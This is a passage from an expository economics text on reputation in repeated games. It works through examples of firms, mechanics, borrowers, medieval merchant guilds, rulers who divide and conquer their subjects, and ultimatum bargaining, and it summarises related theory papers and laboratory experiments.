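| 90% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 13 | 1.85 | 2.07 | 2.10 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 35 | 1.55 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 229 | none | 1.94 | 2.35 |
| 51% | 2.49 | 1.53 | 23,000 | none | none | none |

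At δ = 0.99, complete honesty gives the firm its best guarantee among these five. At δ = 0.999, being honest three times in four gives the best guarantee. Imitating the 51% type guarantees the firm more than 2 only once δ reaches about 0.99999. The firm may do better than these lower bounds, but they suggest that only an extremely patient firm can count on cheating nearly half its customers.

For such a firm, customers' doubts can rule out an equilibrium in which the firm is always honest. Suppose customers assign 1% probability to a type that always makes high effort, 1% to the 51% type and the rest to the normal type. If they expected the normal firm always to be honest, they would attribute a first low effort to the 51% type and go on trusting the firm. The normal firm could therefore cheat once and lose nothing, so permanent honesty is not an equilibrium at any discount factor. As δ approaches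 1, the normal firm gets at least about 2.49 in every equilibrium. Customers can't misjudge it for more than a small part of a very long game, so it can earn that much only by cheating nearly half its customers.

### How often a firm with a reputation is honest

The firm need not always be honest, even when the always-honest type is the only committed type in the prior. For that case, Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, worked out how often a patient player takes its Stackelberg action when opponents see all past actions. In computing this frequency, they discount later rounds at the same rate as payoffs.

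Two constraints determine the answer. Customers trust only when they expect high effort at least half the time, and the firm must average at least 2, because it could get about that much by always being honest. The firm makes the least effort if it divides its rounds between two kinds. In a fraction *q* of rounds it makes high effort half the time, customers trust it, and it averages 2.5. In the others it makes low effort, nobody trusts it, and it gets 1. To average 2 it needs

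2.5*q* + (1 − *q*) ≥ 2,

so *q* is at least 2/3 and the frequency of high effort is at least 1/3. Li and Pei prove that these constraints are sufficient as well as necessary. Every frequency from 1/3 to 1 occurs, to any degree of accuracy, in some equilibrium of a sufficiently patient firm, and no lower frequency does.

In the worst of these equilibria, customers average two thirds of 1.5 plus one third of 1, or about 1.33, while the firm gets 2. That is worse for customers than the half-honest firm above, but the firm does no better than under honest trade, because it loses during stretches of distrust what it gains during stretches of cheating. Customers lose most of the gains from trade and nobody receives them, but the equilibrium isn't exploitative by the definition in use, since the firm gets no more than its benchmark.

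The lower limit depends on how demanding customers are. If they trust only when they expect high effort with probability above γ, and effort costs the firm a fraction *c* of what a customer's trust is worth to it, the limit is

γ(1 − *c*)/(1 − γ*c*).

Here γ and *c* are both 1/2, so the lowest possible frequency of high effort is 1/3. Suppose a government pays customers 0.5 whenever they choose the cheap product. Customers then trust the firm only if they expect high effort at least three times in four, and the lowest possible frequency rises to 3/5. Li and Pei conclude more generally that subsidising the cheap product, or taxing the expensive one, makes the firm more honest in its worst equilibrium. A better alternative therefore protects customers even if they seldom use it.

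The same policy has a different effect when the long-lived player relies on threats. In Li and Pei's version of the entry game, an incumbent chooses between low and normal prices while a rival decides whether to enter. A small subsidy for entry raises the minimum frequency of low prices, because it takes a stronger threat to keep rivals out. Once the subsidy is large enough to make entry worthwhile even when prices are low, the incumbent stops setting low prices altogether.

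### When every type is tempted

It is odd to assume that customers believe a firm might mechanically cheat 49% of the time. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, questions whether any reasonable payoffs would produce such a firm, and replaces commitment types with firms that all want to cheat. They differ only in their cost of high effort, θ, which each firm knows privately. A customer first decides whether to trust the firm. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, the firm gets 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort.

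With only one possible cost, the seller can get at most 1 − θ. When several are possible, Pei finds that a patient seller with cost θ can get at most

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers think possible and γ is again the probability of high effort that they require. The first factor is the seller's mixed Stackelberg payoff. The second is always below 1, so without commitment types the seller never quite gets that payoff. The probability of the lowest cost doesn't appear in the formula, so even a very unlikely low-cost type can raise the ceiling if the seller is patient enough.

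Doubling these payoffs and adding 1 converts them to the scale of the product-choice game. On that scale, a firm whose effort costs 1 can get up to 2 if customers know its cost. The maximum rises to about 2.13 if they think the cost might be 0.8, 2.29 if they think it might be 0.5, and 2.42 if they think it might be 0.2. The lowest-cost type gains nothing from customers' uncertainty. Higher-cost types gain because they can cheat customers who trust them partly because they might be the lowest-cost type.

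The profit is hard to sustain because each low effort makes buyers less optimistic. In the equilibria Pei constructs, a high-cost seller uses up some of its reputation by cheating and then rebuilds it with high effort, until a final phase in which buyers learn nothing more. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, no type randomises after every history, so none behaves like the 51% type, but their frequencies of high effort are still close to that type's. With γ = 1/2, every type except the lowest-cost one makes high effort no more often than low effort, and every type except the highest-cost one makes it at least as often. Types in between therefore make high and low effort equally often in the long run.

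Pei's result puts an upper limit on what the seller can gain from reputation but doesn't guarantee any gain, because there is an equilibrium in which no buyer ever trusts any type of seller.

### When customers also care about quality

The payoff guarantee can fail when customers also care about something hidden, such as a restaurant's ingredients. If diners take hard work as a sign of poor ingredients that need disguising, a reputation for hard work may drive them away. Pei (2018) shows in *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* that ruling out failure for every possible payoff of the long-lived player requires the committed type to be likely enough compared with the normal types whose hidden quality would put opponents off.

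The guarantee holds again if hard work is cheaper for restaurants with good ingredients, customers have only two options, and some further regularity conditions are met. The outcome then depends on how optimistic diners are at the start. If they would trust a kitchen they knew was hard-working, without learning more about its ingredients, a patient restaurant can secure its commitment payoff whatever its ingredients. But it may still cheat from time to time, as in the ordinary product-choice game.

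Restaurants treat pessimistic diners more consistently. Suppose diners trust a hard-working restaurant only if the chance that it has good ingredients is at least one half, and they initially put that chance at 40%. When committed types are rare, Pei finds that all equilibria lead to the same behaviour. Restaurants with good ingredients work hard in every round. Those with bad ingredients choose at the start between always working hard and never doing so. About two thirds of them must choose hard work. Out of every 100 restaurants, 40 with good ingredients and 40 with bad ingredients then work hard, which is just enough good ones for diners to trust them.

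In this case, no restaurant cheats occasionally. Diners start out too pessimistic to trust it, and a single low effort makes them even more pessimistic, which a restaurant can't recover from. Restaurants therefore have less room to cheat when diners start out suspicious about quality than when they start out confident, although some of the restaurants that diners end up trusting have bad ingredients.

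### When others see only the totals

Treating people fairly often means treating them differently based on what they have done. A store that bans only thieves is fair, but outsiders who hear only how many people it has banned can't tell it from a store that bans the same number at random. Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, ask when a long-lived player can still build a reputation for fairness.

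In the main example, adapted here to the store, each visitor either behaves or steals, and stealing benefits the visitor unless it leads to punishment. The store then sees a sign of guilt or innocence that is correct with probability 0.9, and decides whether to ban the visitor. The store's payoffs depend on the sign and its decision.

| | Visitor looks innocent | Visitor looks guilty |
|---|---|---|
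| **Lets the visitor go** | 1 | *y* |
| **Bans the visitor** | *x* | 0 |

Both *x* and *y* are between 0 and 1, so banning always lowers the store's payoff, by 1 − *x* if the visitor looks innocent and by *y* if the visitor looks guilty. If visitors expected the fair rule, they would behave. The store would then ban only the one in ten who looked guilty by mistake, and its payoff would average 0.9.

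Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy *confound-defeating* if the player strictly prefers it to every other strategy that would produce the same record, here the overall frequency of bans. This preference must hold for every reply by opponents that is consistent with the record. Outsiders who see the record can then infer the strategy behind it, because a normal store would have no reason to produce that record in any other way.

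The fair rule passes this test when *x* + *y* < 1, that is, when banning someone who looks innocent lowers the store's payoff more than banning someone who looks guilty. With *x* = *y* = 0.3, for example, a patient store is guaranteed a payoff of nearly 0.9 in every equilibrium, even if visitors initially give the fair type only a tiny probability. If *x* rises to 0.8, banning someone who looks innocent lowers the payoff less, perhaps because such people resist less. Visitors then have no reason to take a record of bans as evidence that the store punishes fairly. They steal, and when the fair type is very unlikely, the store gets only about 0.37, the lowest payoff they can force on it.

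If visitors think the store might be a type that bans people at random at the same rate, the guarantee also requires them to consider the fair type much more likely. The result applies more readily to fair punishment than to fair trade, but both depend on whether later opponents can tell decent conduct from conduct that only looks decent.

### The honest mechanic

Sometimes decent conduct looks dishonest, so a player who wants to seem honest has to behave badly. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, construct a game in which this incentive destroys all the gains from dealing. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, describe that game as a story about a car mechanic.

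Each motorist's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the mechanic and the motorist 1 each, the wrong repair gives them −2 each, and both get 0 if the motorist stays away. (The example works with any two numbers as long as the loss from a wrong repair is greater than the gain from a right one.) The normal mechanic therefore wants the same repair as the motorist. If motorists are sure of this, there is an equilibrium in which they all come, and she does every repair correctly and gets 1 each time.

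Now suppose motorists give a 1% probability to a dishonest type that replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done but not which ones the cars needed. An honest mechanic replaces only half the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that she is dishonest. After eight in a row, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 256:99. Motorists stay away once the odds exceed 2:1, and with no customers she can't do the tune-up that would prove she is honest.

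If the next car after seven replacements in a row really does need an engine, the normal mechanic gets 1 now and nothing afterwards by replacing it. A tune-up gets her −2 now, but it proves that she isn't the dishonest type, and she may then get 1 in every later round. She does better with the tune-up when δ is above 3/4. The motorist can work this out, so he expects the normal mechanic to do a tune-up whatever is wrong with his car. That is worth −0.5 to him on average, so he doesn't come. Seven replacements are therefore enough to end her business. By the same reasoning, so are six, then five, and eventually even the first motorist stays away.

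Later motorists could remove the temptation by giving her little business after a tune-up as well, but this doesn't save her. Let *V*ₑ be her payoff from the next round on if she replaces the engine, and *V*ₜ the same payoff if she does a tune-up. She replaces an engine that needs it only if

δ(*V*ₜ − *V*ₑ) ≤ 3(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.999, a tune-up can leave her at most about 0.003 better off than a replacement. A long enough run of replacements leaves her with nothing, so her expected future payoff must also be small at every earlier stage. A run of 24 is always enough to drive the motorists away, even if she sometimes replaces engines needlessly, which slows their learning. Her average payoff in any equilibrium is therefore at most 2.5(1 − δ²⁴), or about 0.06 at δ = 0.999, compared with the 1 she could get if motorists had no doubt about her type.

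This is an extreme form of withdrawal. Nobody exploits anybody, and the only kind of mechanic who would cheat almost certainly doesn't exist. More patience makes the honest mechanic worse off, because she then values a clean record more than an honest repair.

Ely and colleagues identify the conditions that produce this effect. Opponents must be able to stay away, and staying away must hide what the long-lived player would have done. Every action that would persuade them to come must also risk a signal that points to a bad type, as a needed engine replacement does. The player must have another action that makes the bad signal less likely. Being left alone must be the worst opponents can do to the player, since a harsher punishment could deter the needless tune-up. The bad type must be likely enough compared with types committed to good behaviour.

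The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because the problem can persist even if the honest type is much more likely than the dishonest one, as long as all the committed types are very unlikely. If motorists think it likely enough that the mechanic is always honest, they come anyway and the problem disappears.

The effect doesn't arise in the product-choice game because the firm can show its effort even when customers distrust it. More generally, these conditions are never met when opponents who come can observe the player's action perfectly. For a mechanic, that would mean motorists see what she would have done for either kind of car. Telling motorists how earlier repairs turned out doesn't help unless the information is perfectly accurate. A mechanic can solve the problem by giving away money with a repair if the gift is large enough to attract motorists who expect a tune-up whatever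 their car needs, but a small gift has no effect.

Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss when they all have long-run objectives. A motorist who expected to come back would have a reason to try a mechanic with a poor record, since he would benefit later from what he learned. Short-lived motorists leave that experiment to others. The store in Luo and Wolitzky's example also avoids this problem, because later visitors hear about its bans whatever earlier visitors did.

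### Loans in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested whether people build a reputation for honesty when cheating earns them more in the short run. A borrower played eight periods. In each one, a lender decided whether to make a loan, and the borrower then repaid or kept any money lent. Most borrowers earned more in a single period by keeping the money, but a few earned more by repaying. Lenders knew how common this second type was but not which borrowers belonged to it.

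Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for a version with a different lender in each period, where 33% of borrowers preferred to repay. The tempted borrowers earned 150 francs (the experiment's currency) by keeping a loan, 60 by repaying it and 10 if they got none. A lender earned 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and earned 10 by refusing. A lender should therefore lend when the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 79%. Working backwards from the last period, as with the racketeer's 100 shops, gives the following predictions for a borrower who has received and repaid every earlier loan.

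| Period | Chance that the lender lends | Chance that a tempted borrower repays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 81% |
| 5 | 64% | 65% |
| 6 | 64% | 58% |
| 7 | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 64% | 0% |

After many repetitions of the eight-period game, Camerer and Weigelt's subjects behaved roughly like this, except that tempted borrowers kept repaying for longer, and repaid more often, than predicted. This makes sense if lenders arrived with their own beliefs about borrowers. Camerer and Weigelt estimate that lenders acted as if a further 17% of borrowers preferred to repay, beyond those the experimenters had paid to do so. In the 33% version, this extra belief would lead tempted borrowers to repay with certainty for at least one more period.

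The estimate is plausible, since some people do dislike cheating, but it doesn't seem to hold across settings. Schmidt fitted several modified versions of the theory to data from this and another set of experiments. Some versions explained the departures from equilibrium well, but the amount of modification they needed varied between designs. The theory therefore explains the pattern of trust better than it predicts the amount.

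Schmidt also developed a version in which players believe that anyone may occasionally do the wrong thing by accident. In the standard theory, a single default reveals a tempted borrower and ends all lending. If lenders allow for accidents, a borrower with a good record can default once and still get another loan, while one with a bad record can't, so trusted borrowers have some room to cheat. But too many accidents destroy the incentive to repay. With the payoffs above, once chance decides more than about 29% of moves, a tempted borrower no longer repays in the seventh period, because even a good record is too unlikely to bring another loan.

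In *Is reputation good or bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin tested for both the mechanic's problem and the borrower's opportunity. They varied whether short-lived players could see the long-lived player's past choices, in games where theory predicts that being observed should help the long-lived player and in games where it should hurt. Being observed seldom hurt the long-lived player, and it helped less than theory predicts. When long-lived players had to choose between their reputation and the other player's interests, they usually favored the other player. The mechanic's business collapses only if motorists expect her to do a bad repair to protect her record, and a mechanic who cares about her customers is less likely to do that.

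## Retaliation by short-lived victims acting together

A victim who meets the long-lived player only once has no selfish reason to retaliate. Suppose a shopkeeper who has just paid the racketeer could slash his tyres, which would lower her payoff by 0.5 and his by 3. If every shopkeeper did this, he would lose 1 at each shop and give up the racket, leaving them each with 1 instead of 0. But he won't come back to her, so slashing his tyres would only lower her own payoff from 0 to −0.5, while later shopkeepers would get all the benefit.

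Later shopkeepers could promise to reward a shopkeeper who punishes at a loss. But each of them also plays only once, and would lose by rewarding her for something she had already done. Purely self-interested short-lived players therefore never punish at a loss, however many people would gain from it.

### Staying away from a dishonest ruler

Refusing to deal with a cheat can be in a person's own interest, and medieval merchants used such refusals against rulers. A ruler who wanted foreign trade would promise to protect visiting merchants. Once they arrived, he could save money by letting others rob them, or confiscate their goods himself. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds, the associations that represented traders abroad, made such promises credible. Greif (2006) restates their model in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

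The merchants in the model return every season, so they are not strictly short-lived. But each accounts for so little of the ruler's trade that a merchant who threatens to stay away has little more leverage over the ruler than a one-time visitor.

If *x* merchants come in a season, they trade goods worth *f*(*x*) in total. This value peaks at *x*\*, the efficient volume of trade. The ruler takes a share τ in tax and spends a share *c* on protection, which leaves him with (τ − *c*)*f*(*x*). If he abuses a fraction ε of the merchants by not protecting them, he saves ε*cf*(*x*), and those merchants pay the tax and get nothing for their goods. The fair benchmark is the agreed tax with protection for everyone.

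For example, a town's efficient volume might be 1,000 merchants, with *x* merchants trading goods worth *x*(2,000 − *x*)/10. Trade at the efficient volume is then worth 100,000, or 100 per merchant. With a tax of 10% and protection costs of 5%, the ruler saves 5 by abusing one merchant. If δ = 0.9, losing 1 in every later season is as bad for him as losing 9 now.

| Who stays away after the ruler abuses one merchant | Ruler's gain now | Later loss, in today's terms |
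|---|---|---|
| The victim | 5 | 0.045 |
| The victim and four others who hear of it | 5 | 1.1 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 5 | 45,000 |

The victim's own threat fails because the ruler loses little when he leaves. An average merchant brings in 5 a season after costs, but when one leaves, the other 999 trade almost as much as all 1,000 did, and the total value falls by only 0.1. Greif shows that the threat fails at the efficient volume regardless of the tax, the protection costs or the ruler's patience, because *f* is flat at its peak.

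Word of mouth doesn't deter the ruler if it reaches only a few merchants per victim. Greif's proof treats the merchants as a continuum, so the ruler can always choose a group of victims so small that he won't miss them or the people they tell. With a finite number of merchants, the threat of retaliation fails only if too few hear of each abuse. In this example, 11 informed merchants per victim would be enough to deter the ruler, but a town with a million merchants would need 334.

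If everyone stays away, the ruler loses his average revenue from each merchant instead of the tiny amount that the last one adds. Since he would lose all his trade anyway, he might as well abuse everybody at once, but that gains him 5,000 and loses him 45,000. With a full boycott, honest protection is an equilibrium when

*c* ≤ (τ − *c*)δ/(1 − δ),

or δ ≥ *c*/τ, which is 1/2 here.

### Merchants who break the boycott

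A guild can organise a boycott just by announcing it. If everyone then expects the ruler to cheat any merchant who still comes, the ruler expects no trade next season whatever he does, so he has no reason to protect anyone now. Staying away is therefore each merchant's best response, even if he plays only once. Since no merchant has to make a sacrifice, shared memory is enough to sustain the boycott.

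Greif finds these expectations implausible, since a ruler desperate for trade would welcome the few merchants who came. As trade shrinks, each remaining merchant becomes more valuable to the ruler, until a merchant's individual threat to leave is again enough to deter abuse. In the example, individual threats are enough to protect up to 941 merchants. A ruler who abused 59 of the 1,000 would save 295. If the other 941 ignored the boycott, he would lose only about 157 in later revenue, so the boycott wouldn't deter him.

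On this view, guilds also had to discipline their own members. Many guilds held exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and members who broke a boycott could lose those rights. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, an offender could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants. Anyone who ignored this exclusion paid a fine of 5 shillings.

The German merchants' disputes with Bruges are the strongest evidence, because the merchants' organisation changed while the town stayed the same. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg, and two years later Bruges agreed to new terms. It then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. Greif argues that this was because the German association in Bruges had authority only over merchants who were there, and couldn't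 stop others from coming in their place.

The German towns soon learned to discipline one another. When they stopped selling food to Norway in 1284, they posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers, and a famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading post abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreign merchants. Bruges gave in, and its trade grew for the next fifty years.

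Genoa also tried to enforce a boycott among its own merchants. It banned trade with the Persian city of Tabriz after the city's ruler confiscated Genoese goods in 1340. Three years later a Genoese merchant fell ill on his way to China and went home through Tabriz, and his father had to defend him before Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted him because he had been ill and had carried no merchandise.

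### Did guilds protect merchants or exploit consumers?

Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*, dispute this history. They point out that most guilds were associations of local traders with monopolies granted by their own rulers, and that only a minority set up branches abroad. A local merchant couldn't easily boycott the town where he lived, and a ruler strong enough to rob him could also punish him for trying. So protection against foreign rulers can't explain why most guilds arose.

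In *Social Capital and Collusion*, Dessí and Ogilvie add that fights between rival guilds caused much of the insecurity merchants complained of. Large ports usually had half a dozen or more foreign guilds, so a ruler could mistreat one and trade with the rest. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. During a German embargo on Bruges that began in 1358, merchants from inside and outside the German alliance smuggled goods in, and the Flemish rulers later rewarded Kampen and Nuremberg for breaking the embargo. Greif stresses that Cologne turned down a similar offer and that Bruges came to terms in 1360. Dessí and Ogilvie accept that the embargo hurt Flanders, so a boycott by a large group can work even when some merchants break it.

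Their own explanation is that rulers sold monopolies to guilds. In their model, a ruler can't see how strong local demand is, but a tax collector can, and he keeps part of the revenue in good years. A guild is rich enough to pay for its monopoly in advance. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, each unit costs merchants 2, and *q* units sell for 10 − *q* each in a bad year and 2(10 − *q*) each in a good one. If the ruler can't stop the collector from colluding with merchants, he sets the tax to suit a bad year. Consumers then pay 6 per unit every year, and the ruler receives 16 a year. A guild would charge 6 in bad years and 11 in good ones, and could pay the ruler an average of 28.25 a year.

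If this is right, the same organisation that stops a ruler from exploiting merchants may help him exploit their customers. The historians Gelderblom and Grafe call Dessí and Ogilvie's view anachronistic and argue that guilds did protect long-distance traders against crime, war and confiscation. Greif's chapter is compatible with both accounts. He grants that towns often set up guilds for other purposes, and that the German alliance later crushed its competitors. His position there is narrower than the 1994 paper's claim that guilds emerged so that rulers could make credible promises.

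Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, criticize the model itself. In the example, the ruler saves 5 by abusing the last merchant, although that merchant adds only 0.1 to the value of trade. If protecting this extra 0.1 costs the usual 5%, the ruler saves only 0.005 and loses 0.045 later, so the victim's own threat is enough without a guild. Greif had argued that a fixed cost per merchant would tempt the ruler even more. Von der Fehr and Harbord reply that such a cost also lowers the efficient number of merchants, so the last one is still worth something to the ruler. But they accept that the original conclusion holds if rulers confiscate goods, as the ruler of Tabriz did.

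They also doubt that guilds needed to punish members who broke a boycott. Merchants often lifted an embargo once the ruler compensated the victims. Genoa did so in 1344 when Tabriz offered to repay its merchants, and in 1407 England negotiated compensation for German merchants' losses to pirates to avoid a boycott. A ruler who can recover all his trade by paying a modest sum has little reason to treat a few embargo-breakers well. He would rather cheat them and then settle with the guild, so merchants stay away even without the threat of punishment by the guild. The guild must still limit its membership, because otherwise trade would grow past the efficient volume.

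This makes boycotts by self-interested merchants more believable, but it doesn't explain why the German towns evidently expected some merchants to break them. The towns patrolled the Danish Straits and made breaking their embargo on Novgorod punishable by death.

### Robbing one group and paying another

Some victims can defend themselves only if several groups resist at once. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats citizens' defence of their rights against a ruler as this kind of coordination problem and applies the idea to England's Glorious Revolution. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assign payoffs to the model. A ruler faces two groups, A and B. Each group pays 1 to resist, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. A robbed group loses 6, half of which is destroyed.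 If the ruler robs only A, he gives B 1 of the remaining 3.

| The ruler | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robs nobody | (6, 8, 8) | (6, 7, 8) | (6, 8, 7) | (0, 7, 7) |
| Robs A and pays B | (8, 2, 9) | (8, 1, 9) | (8, 2, 8) | (0, 7, 7) |
| Robs both | (12, 2, 2) | (12, 1, 2) | (12, 2, 1) | (0, 7, 7) |

If the ruler robs both groups, A and B, they can defend themselves even if they will never meet him again. Each gets 7 if both resist, and a group that gives in while the other resists gets 2, so resisting together is worthwhile within the round and needs no later reward. Joint resistance can still fail, because a group that resists alone gets 1.

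If the ruler robs only A, B gets 9 by staying quiet and at most 8 by resisting. A can't win alone, so A gives in too. With these numbers, a self-interested B would stay quiet even without the bribe, because B would get 8 by doing so and 7 by joining a successful revolt.

Repetition can change B's decision if the groups last longer than one round, as a guild or a religious community can even though its members come and go. Two very different equilibria are then possible.

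| | Exploitative equilibrium | Restrained equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler | Robs A in every round | Robs nobody |
| The groups | Resist only if he robs both | Resist any robbery together |
| If a group fails to resist | Nothing changes | The ruler robs both from then on, and neither resists |
| Payoffs | (8, 2, 9) | (6, 8, 8) |
| Patience the groups need | None | δ ≥ 1/4 |

In the restrained equilibrium, suppose the ruler robs A anyway. If B helps, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round. If it stays quiet, it gets 9 now and 2 ever after. Helping is therefore worthwhile when

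7(1 − δ) + 8δ ≥ 9(1 − δ) + 2δ,

which gives the threshold of 1/4. The ruler himself needs no patience, because joint resistance leaves him with 0 in the round when he robs someone. But if B cares only about the current round, it never helps A and the restrained equilibrium disappears.

Compared with the fair-rule benchmark of (6, 8, 8), the exploitative equilibrium makes A bear the whole loss and leaves B better off. Cason and Mui also point out that repetition helps the ruler as well as his victims. If B comes to A's aid, the ruler can rob B in the next round and offer A the bribe.

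### Divide and conquer in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested the game on more than 500 people at two universities, describing the choices in neutral language. In some sessions they formed new groups of three at random in every round, which comes closest to a ruler who meets short-lived victims. In others, the same people stayed together for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or until a die roll ended the game, after eight rounds on average. In some sessions, the two responders could tell each other whether they intended to resist, using nonbinding messages that the leader didn't see. The table gives averages for the rounds after the first 20 in each session.

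| How long groups last | Leader robs, no messages | Leader robs, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Random length | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

The joint resistance rate is how often both responders resisted when the leader robbed only one of them. The leader gets 8 from robbing one responder, or 0 if both resist, and 6 from robbing nobody. In a single round, robbery therefore earns him more on average as long as joint resistance is below 25%. Only one of the eight rates in the table is higher, so most leaders had little reason to stop.

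Without messages, robbery was clearly rarer than in the one-round game only when groups stayed together for 50 rounds. Fear of reprisals seems to be part of the reason shorter games didn't clearly reduce it. In nine games of eight rounds, the leader robbed one responder in the first round and only the other resisted. In eight of those nine, the leader then targeted the one who had resisted. Cason and Mui also ran eight-round games in which they shuffled the responders' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before. The favoured responder's resistance rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance from 8.4% to 24.8%.

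Messages helped most when they came from the responder whom the leader was trying to buy off. If that responder didn't announce an intention to resist, joint resistance followed less than 4% of the time, even when the victim announced one. If both did, it followed between 48% and 70% of the time.

Free conversation seems to help victims resist together much more than a choice between two signals does. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), Cason and Mui report that it raised successful joint resistance from 15% to 58%. At that rate, a leader who robs one responder averages about 3.4, compared with the 6 he gets by leaving both alone. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) gave each role to a group instead of one person and found the same rates of robbery and resistance, which makes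 the results somewhat easier to apply to organisations. However, the subjects risked only a small loss by resisting, while a real ruler could imprison people who resist.

Self-interest can't explain why messages reduced robbery in games between strangers. A favoured responder who will never meet the victim again earns more by not resisting the leader, whatever either of them has promised. Cason and Mui conclude that some people dislike the leader's conduct enough to give up money to defeat it, much as people reject insulting offers in ultimatum bargaining.

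### Victims who will pay to punish

A dislike of unfairness changes a victim's best response, which can change the long-lived player's Stackelberg action. A simple way to model this dislike is to subtract α from the victim's payoff for every unit the long-lived player gets above its fair benchmark.

In the tribute game, the racketeer's benchmark is 0 and a compliant shopkeeper gives him 2. Paying is now worth −2α to her, while a fight is worth −1. If α is above 1/2, she refuses even when she is certain that he will fight. A racketeer committed to fighting would then get −1 instead of 2. Giving way becomes his Stackelberg action and earns him 0, so he no longer gains from a reputation for violence.

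This assumes that he must demand everything or nothing. Suppose he can ask for a share *s* of her takings, and that his payoff from a compliant shopkeeper is 2*s*. If she expects a fight when she refuses, she pays when

1 − *s* − 2α*s* ≥ −1, or *s* ≤ 2/(1 + 2α).

The victim will pay up to two thirds of her takings when α = 1 and up to two fifths when α = 2. The racketeer's Stackelberg action is to demand about that much and fight anyone who refuses, which earns him about 1.33 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. He can still exploit her, but her resentment lowers the payoff that the reputation theorem guarantees him if he is patient.

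Shopkeepers probably differ in how much they resent him, and he can't always tell them apart. Suppose a fraction λ have α = 1 and the rest are purely self-interested. If he demands everything and fights all refusals, he averages

2(1 − λ) − λ = 2 − 3λ.

If he asks for two thirds, everyone pays and he gets 1.33. He does better with this smaller demand when λ exceeds 2/9, about 22%. Above that level, the resentful shopkeepers also protect the self-interested ones, who keep a third of their takings without having to refuse. Below it, he still demands everything, and the resentful shopkeepers are beaten for refusing, which benefits nobody.

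Divide and conquer has a similar threshold. The ruler's benchmark is 6, so a B who shares this dislike gets 9 − 2α by letting him rob A and 7 by helping to defeat him. If α is at least 1, B helps whenever it expects A to resist. Let *r* be the probability that B is of this type. A self-interested A then gets 1 + 6*r* on average by resisting and 2 by giving in, so it resists when *r* is at least 1/6. The ruler expects 8(1 − *r*) from robbing A. Once *r* reaches 1/4, this is no more than the 6 he gets by robbing nobody.

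A dislike of unfairness makes resistance possible but doesn't ensure it, because both groups may still stay quiet if each expects the other to. A ruler who assumes the groups will choose the reply that is worst for him, as the definition of the Stackelberg action requires, will still leave both alone when *r* is above 1/4. The groups' dislike of unfairness also gives him a reason to prevent them from talking to each other, or to listen in. Cason and Mui cite China's rule that microblog users must register under their real names.

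In the product-choice game, suppose a customer who discovers that the firm has cheated her can complain publicly, which lowers her own payoff by 0.5 and the firm's by 2. A self-interested customer never complains. But a firm that cheats gets 3, which is 1 above its benchmark, so a customer with α above 1/2 prefers to complain. Cheating such a customer earns the firm 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it gets from high effort.

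Honest trade is now an equilibrium even in a single round. The firm also no longer gains by committing to cheat just under half of its customers, because a firm that chooses high effort with probability *p* gets 1 + *p* from customers who trust it, which is highest at *p* = 1. If only some customers would complain and the firm can't tell which, honesty is better for the firm than cheating only when more than half of them would complain.

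## When the exploited player is long-lived

A long-lived player can gain from punishing unfair treatment even without resenting it, because punishing it today may bring better terms tomorrow. In ultimatum bargaining, for example, a proposer offers a responder a share of 10 units. If the responder accepts, they divide the units that way, and if he rejects, both get nothing. Suppose one long-lived responder meets a series of short-lived proposers, each of whom makes one whole-number offer of at least 1. The fair benchmark is an equal split, (5, 5).

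In a single round, a self-interested responder accepts 1 because the alternative is 0, so the proposer offers 1 and keeps 9. When short-lived proposers exploit a long-lived responder this way, the same division in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game for any δ. If proposers expect him to accept whatever they offer, he only loses 1 by rejecting an offer.

Repetition also allows better terms. Suppose he rejects every offer below some standard *m*, and proposers offer exactly *m* until he first accepts less, after which they all offer 1. The most tempting offer below his standard is *m* − 1. Accepting it gives him *m* − 1 now and 1 in every later round, while rejecting it gives him 0 now and *m* later. Rejecting is worthwhile when

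δ*m* ≥ (1 − δ)(*m* − 1) + δ,

which reduces to δ ≥ 1/2 for every *m* above 1. A responder with that much patience can sustain any standard from 2 to 9, or none at all.

### A reputation for refusing

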